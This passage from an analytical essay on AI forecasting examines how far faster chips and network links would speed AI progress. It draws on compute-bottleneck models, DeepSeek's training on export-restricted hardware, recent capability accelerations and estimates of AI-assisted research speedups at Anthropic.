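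The forecasters have also moved their dates by much more than that within a few months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was new measurements of time horizons. Another was that Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year.

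### How far compute limits research

The value of extra compute depends on whether millions of AI systems doing research could make rapid progress without more chips. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on existing hardware. Faster infrastructure might bring such an explosion forward, but it would not be necessary.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the model of data-movement limits, considers this unlikely. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. He argued that AI research needs experimental compute and data as well as thinking, so a huge increase in thinking alone would soon bring little benefit. He also observed that many important software advances work only at large scale, so researchers can't find or use them without a lot of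 compute.

Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that three advances that do not depend on scale together cut the compute needed by about 3.5-fold in a test on a small model. Documented gains from advances that do depend on scale are 10- to 50-fold or more. The comparison mixes a small experiment with published results for larger models, so the true gap may differ.

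Davidson had already answered a similar argument from Epoch AI, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He started from a formula that economists use for production with two inputs:

**speed of progress = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Labour here means thinking by people or AI, and the formula sets today's compute, labour and speed to 1. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, progress has a maximum speed for a given amount of compute, however much labour a developer adds. If ρ is zero, speed equals the square root of the product of compute and labour, so it has no maximum.

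Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies ρ = −0.4. Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely for AI research. The second column of the table comes from his analysis, and the other two apply the same formula to a doubling of compute.

| ρ | Maximum speed with today's compute | Speed-up from doubling compute, today's labour | Speed-up from doubling compute, 1,000 times the labour |
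|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 6× | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| 0 | No maximum | 1.4× | 1.4× |

The disagreement about ρ hardly affects the value of a faster cluster with today's labour, but it starts to matter once AI labour is abundant. If Erdil is right that compute limits research, the pace of progress will then rise almost in proportion to compute, and faster infrastructure will be more valuable than it is now.

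Davidson gives several reasons why factory data may exaggerate the limit. Most studies of this data cover small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by a thousand or more. They also cover extra workers but not smarter ones. Over longer periods, businesses find new ways of working that suit whichever input is plentiful.

Davidson's argument about experiments is more specific to AI. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms do not reduce the compute those need. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments those chips can run has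 fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving.

That is a good objection to a strict limit, but it does not show that research could continue at the same pace with a fixed supply of chips, because total experimental compute was growing throughout that decade. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI developers to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, but the two versions of their calculation gave opposite answers. The value of ρ is therefore unsettled, and Davidson calls his conclusions tentative.

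He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Erdil gives about a 10 percent chance to a different event, in which algorithmic progress runs ten times as fast for at least a few months within the next decade while the stock of compute at most doubles. The two forecasters' odds are closer than one would expect from their timelines.

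Estimates that leave out the compute limit also differ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60 percent chance that software progress accelerates after AI automates AI research. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, improvements in research taste alone cause such an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations.

### What each view implies for faster infrastructure

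In Erdil's forecast, compute matters mainly for running AI workers, not for training them. He expects AI work to become more important than human work when the world's AI chips perform more computation than all human brains combined. He calculates that $10 trillion of yearly spending could buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years, compared with 4 × 10²¹ from all of Nvidia's data center chips at the end of 2024.

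That is a 25,000-fold increase, or about 1.66-fold a year on average. At that pace, doubling the useful output of every AI chip in the world would save about 16 months out of the 20 years. Better links in one company's training cluster would contribute very little to that doubling.

To get 20 years, Erdil also assumes that the AI industry's revenue growth will slow. The AI Futures Project reports in its August update that Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but expects that growth to slow soon. If the slowdown comes later than Erdil assumed, companies could afford the chips sooner, and a doubling in output would save fewer months.

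In Davidson's scenario, doubling compute would save less time, but not a trivial amount. Suppose a software explosion takes one year on existing hardware. With ρ at zero, doubling compute makes research 1.4 times as fast throughout, so the explosion takes about 8½ months. With ρ at −0.2 and a thousand times today's labour, it takes about 7 months. But developers would have little time to install new links during the explosion, so they would need to finish the upgrade before it began.

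### When AI improves its own infrastructure

AI could also speed up hardware development. Better models would help engineers design faster chips and links, and clusters built with them would train still better models. If this feedback became strong enough, faster infrastructure would keep raising the pace of progress instead of raising it only once.

The strength of this feedback loop depends on how long each round takes. AI that improves communication software can speed up the same cluster within days or weeks. A better chip or network link must be designed, tested and manufactured, and may then wait years for a new data center or chip factory.

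Speeding up one stage doesn't shorten the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a new link takes 18 months to design, 12 to test and manufacture, and 12 to install, and that training a model on it takes another 6, for a total of 48 months. If AI made design ten times as fast, it would save about 16 months, and the whole process would still take about 32. To get below 30 months, AI would also have to speed up manufacturing, installation or training.

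Even a strong effect at this pace would raise compute growth only moderately. If every 48-month round doubled compute beyond the existing trend, yearly growth would rise from fivefold to about sixfold. With 32-month rounds, it would rise to about 6.5-fold. Links could not double compute every round because utilization has a ceiling, so most of the later gains would have to come from better chips or more of them.

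AI companies can get more chips from existing factories for a while by outbidding other buyers. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated in 2025 that AI used only 5 to 10 percent of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips. Once AI uses most of that capacity, growth will depend on new factories, and AI that designs better chips will do little to get those factories built sooner.

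Erdil expects the feedback to work through the whole economy. He thinks AI has to automate much of the economy before the extra output can pay for far more chips, factories and research. The loop could then become very powerful, but it would start too late to make the automation of remote work happen much sooner.

The AI Futures Project leaves automated hardware research out of its model, so its forecasters adjust for it by judgment. In 2025, Lifland raised from 43 to 60 percent his probability that superintelligence would arrive less than three years after an Automated Coder, partly because AI might speed up hardware research and production. Halstead thinks that, with these effects included, the transition from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything is quite unlikely to take more than five years. Both adjustments shorten the period after the Automated Coder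 arrives but don't change when it arrives.

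## What happened to capability when infrastructure changed

Nobody has tested these forecasts by training frontier models on faster and slower links and comparing how soon each reached the same capability. The closest case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had to train on chips with slower links. Other evidence comes from years when capability improved faster but compute growth did not speed up, and from projects that made one part of AI development much faster.

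### DeepSeek's slower links

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of AI chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, for Chinese customers. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, the links inside a server carry 400 gigabytes per second for each H800, counting both directions, compared with 900 for each H100. Between servers, DeepSeek's GPUs had the same network speed as Meta's had for Llama 3, with a 400-gigabit-per-second card for each GPU.

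DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. It spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that the resulting communication took about as long as the arithmetic, so without any overlap the chips would have waited for half the time. DeepSeek avoided most of that wait in four ways:

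1. It did without tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links, and relied on a 16-way pipeline and expert parallelism.
2. It let each token use experts on at most four servers. The token's data crosses the slower network once per server, and the faster links inside the server then pass it to the right GPUs.
3. It sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the outgoing traffic. The results still came back in 16 bits.
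4. It fed small batches into the pipeline from both ends, so each GPU could do arithmetic for one batch while it transferred data for another.

DeepSeek reports that this schedule can hide all of the expert and pipeline traffic, but each GPU sets aside 20 of its 132 processing units for communication. Pipeline gaps also took up 2.1 seconds of a typical 19.9-second step.

These two losses give a rough upper limit on how much the slower links slowed training. If faster links had freed all 20 units for arithmetic and let DeepSeek eliminate the pipeline gaps, the run would have been about 1.3 times as fast. That equals two months of growth in training compute at the fivefold rate. The actual slowdown was probably smaller, because H100 clusters also have pipeline gaps and use processing units for communication. But the estimate leaves out the time engineers spent writing communication software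 and any harm the four-server limit did to the model.

The number of chips probably mattered more. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but its engineers write that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over 2,000. A full-size cluster would have had about eight times as many chips, equivalent to more than 15 months of growth.

DeepSeek ran one direct comparison of two networks that differed in layout but not in link speed. A training step took 19.93 seconds on one and 19.95 on the other, a difference within measurement error. The new layout's advantage was its lower cost, which the engineers estimate at about $4,400 per connection for a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network.

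Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments. The main run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimating 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. That is roughly a twelfth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Meta's model but more communication. Slower links evidently did not lead DeepSeek to choose a design that communicates less.

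In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, R1, followed in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first. V3 was much further behind in training compute. The largest known training run of 2024 used about 15 times as much, a difference equal to 20 months of growth in training compute. Better algorithms must have made up for much of that difference, although companies' own benchmark comparisons tend to make their models look better than they are.

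Slower links may have hurt DeepSeek more in generating text. Its engineers calculate that communication alone would limit V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user on their network between servers, compared with about 1,200 on the links of an NVL72 rack. They stress that the 1,200 figure is theoretical, and it also ignores latency. They measured a delay of 3.3 microseconds for even a tiny message inside a server, and each token requires 244 exchanges in their schedule, so latency would cut the limit to about 600. That is still nine times the limit on the slower network, and the extra speed would help with reinforcement learning as well as with serving users.

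Huawei's CloudMatrix now offers Chinese companies a larger group of chips joined by fast links. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's finished models on it, but does not show whether the system helps train better ones.

### An acceleration without faster compute growth

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

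Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several possible trends for four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizons and a collection of mathematics benchmarks. The exception was WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems.

The size of the change is less certain. Index scores from before 2023 are rough. Epoch AI also acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that its method looks for a single break, although real accelerations may be gradual.

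Compute growth did not speed up at the same time. The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but the best models often came from smaller runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold annual growth, they would have used 56 times as much. If capability depended on training compute alone, progress should have slowed.

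Reinforcement learning is the most obvious explanation for the acceleration. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it had trained with this method to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, which is close to the earlier pace. But developers also shifted their effort to reasoning models, which may partly explain why the others improved more slowly.

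Some of the gain may also come from computation used when models answer questions. Reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer, and companies can often improve the answers by having them generate even more. Reinforcement learning and longer answers arrived together, so benchmark trends can't be used to separate their effects. If longer answers account for much of the progress, faster links improve capability by speeding up generation, even when they don't help pre-training.

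Nvidia's new NVL72 racks cannot have started the acceleration, because they reached customers in quantity only in 2025, after both breaks that Epoch AI found. They may have helped sustain it, since reinforcement learning and long answers both depend on generating text, which the racks do much faster than older servers. Nobody has measured how much slower progress would have been without them.

A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, argues that reinforcement learning gave developers the equivalent of about two years of ordinary progress without faster growth in compute costs. That breaks the pattern Whitfill and colleagues found, in which time horizons and compute grew together. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. So far, Epoch AI's index has kept rising steadily.

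Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, may be a case where more compute produced a jump in capability. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the improvement could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic cannot sustain. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model, cites a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that it took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That would be twice the estimate for Grok 4, but less than the roughly 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP expected by then if training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4. The run may therefore have been a big step for Anthropic but not unusually large for the industry.

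Anthropic also credits research advances, which it says its staff made without much help from AI. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the jump came from compute.

### GPT-5 and the larger model before it

GPT-4.5 was the very large model in Lockwood's argument against scaling. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks used less training compute. By contrast, each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times as much as the one before. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

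In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did as well as this trend predicted or better, so its results do not show that scaling had stopped working. However, a cheaper method offered more improvement.

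Epoch AI illustrates the difference with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. The new reasoning techniques could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI bases this tenfold saving on limited data, and the figure varies by benchmark. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold saving equals 17 months of growth, more than twice the 7.4 months from the best result in Lightmatter's simulation.

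OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had. It was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

Infrastructure may have contributed to this choice. Reinforcement learning relies on generated text, which large models produce more slowly and at greater cost. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood lists prices for GPT-4.5 that were 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output. Larger groups of chips connected by fast links could have made such a model cheaper to run. Nesov expects bigger racks to lead to bigger models for the same reason.

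Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Better links between the clusters might have made such a large model more practical, but they would not have supplied the missing training data.

GPT-5 therefore weakens the case that a better model needs a larger final training run, but it is weaker evidence against the need for more compute overall. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

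Epoch AI also expected the exception to be brief. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training spending would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of the largest pre-training run in the example. Tripling it after that would require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but has not disclosed how much compute it used to train them.

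### Faster parts and a faster whole

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, had made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent. These figures are consistent if that piece had taken about 5 percent of the training time, because making it 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by 19 percent. In that case, even an instant version would have saved only 5 percent. Similarly, faster links can save at most the share of training time spent waiting for data to move across them.

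Anthropic's results show a much bigger gap between speedup on one task and overall progress. On a test of speeding up training code, its models improved from making the code about 3 times as fast to 52 times as fast. Yet in September 2026, the company found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an estimate from that month's Claude Opus 5.5 system card that the pace was at least 1.5 times what it had been earlier.

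Later estimates are higher. The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, put the speedup at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

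METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic was still adding compute, but not at an increasing rate. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for this long. METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

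Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4 times. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who led the 2018 study of batch size, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. But he wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

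Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Within days of METR's report, the company changed its position on whether it had met that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a system card of 9 November in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

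The acceleration is much smaller than the gains individual employees report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and even if they were accurate, the company would not be 12 times as fast. A commenter on a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa explains that if coding takes half of the work and nothing can speed up or replace the other half, even instant coding can only double the output.

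Chips could become one of the things that remain slow, and Davidson's formula implies that a faster cluster would then be more valuable. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in compute, algorithms or data over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

In a 2024 study of language models released since 2012, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Training compute grew fivefold a year. By this estimate, compute accounted for about 61 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, and algorithms for the other 39 percent.

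Such a division assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but when Gundlach and colleagues combined the gains from individual improvements, using small experiments and earlier studies, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

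Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, the leading language models before 2017, with transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a moderate level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more compute with either design. The researchers estimated that the difference was about 77-fold at the scale of the largest training runs of 2017, close to the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the change.

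It is hard to tell whether compute or algorithms caused the growth from 7.9 to 29. A developer with a small cluster could have invented the transformer and seen a modest improvement, but the rest of the gain appeared only when developers trained larger models.

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that later refinements to the transformer and a better method of updating parameters saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale they tested. A faster cluster would not make such improvements more valuable.

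If future advances resemble the transformer, some of the progress that seems to come from algorithms alone actually comes from larger training runs. The time saved by doubling all research compute would then rise from 2.9 months, the estimate if algorithms improve regardless of compute, toward 5.2 months, the estimate if their improvement depends on it. The evidence for such large, scale-dependent gains comes mainly from one design change that developers made nearly a decade ago.
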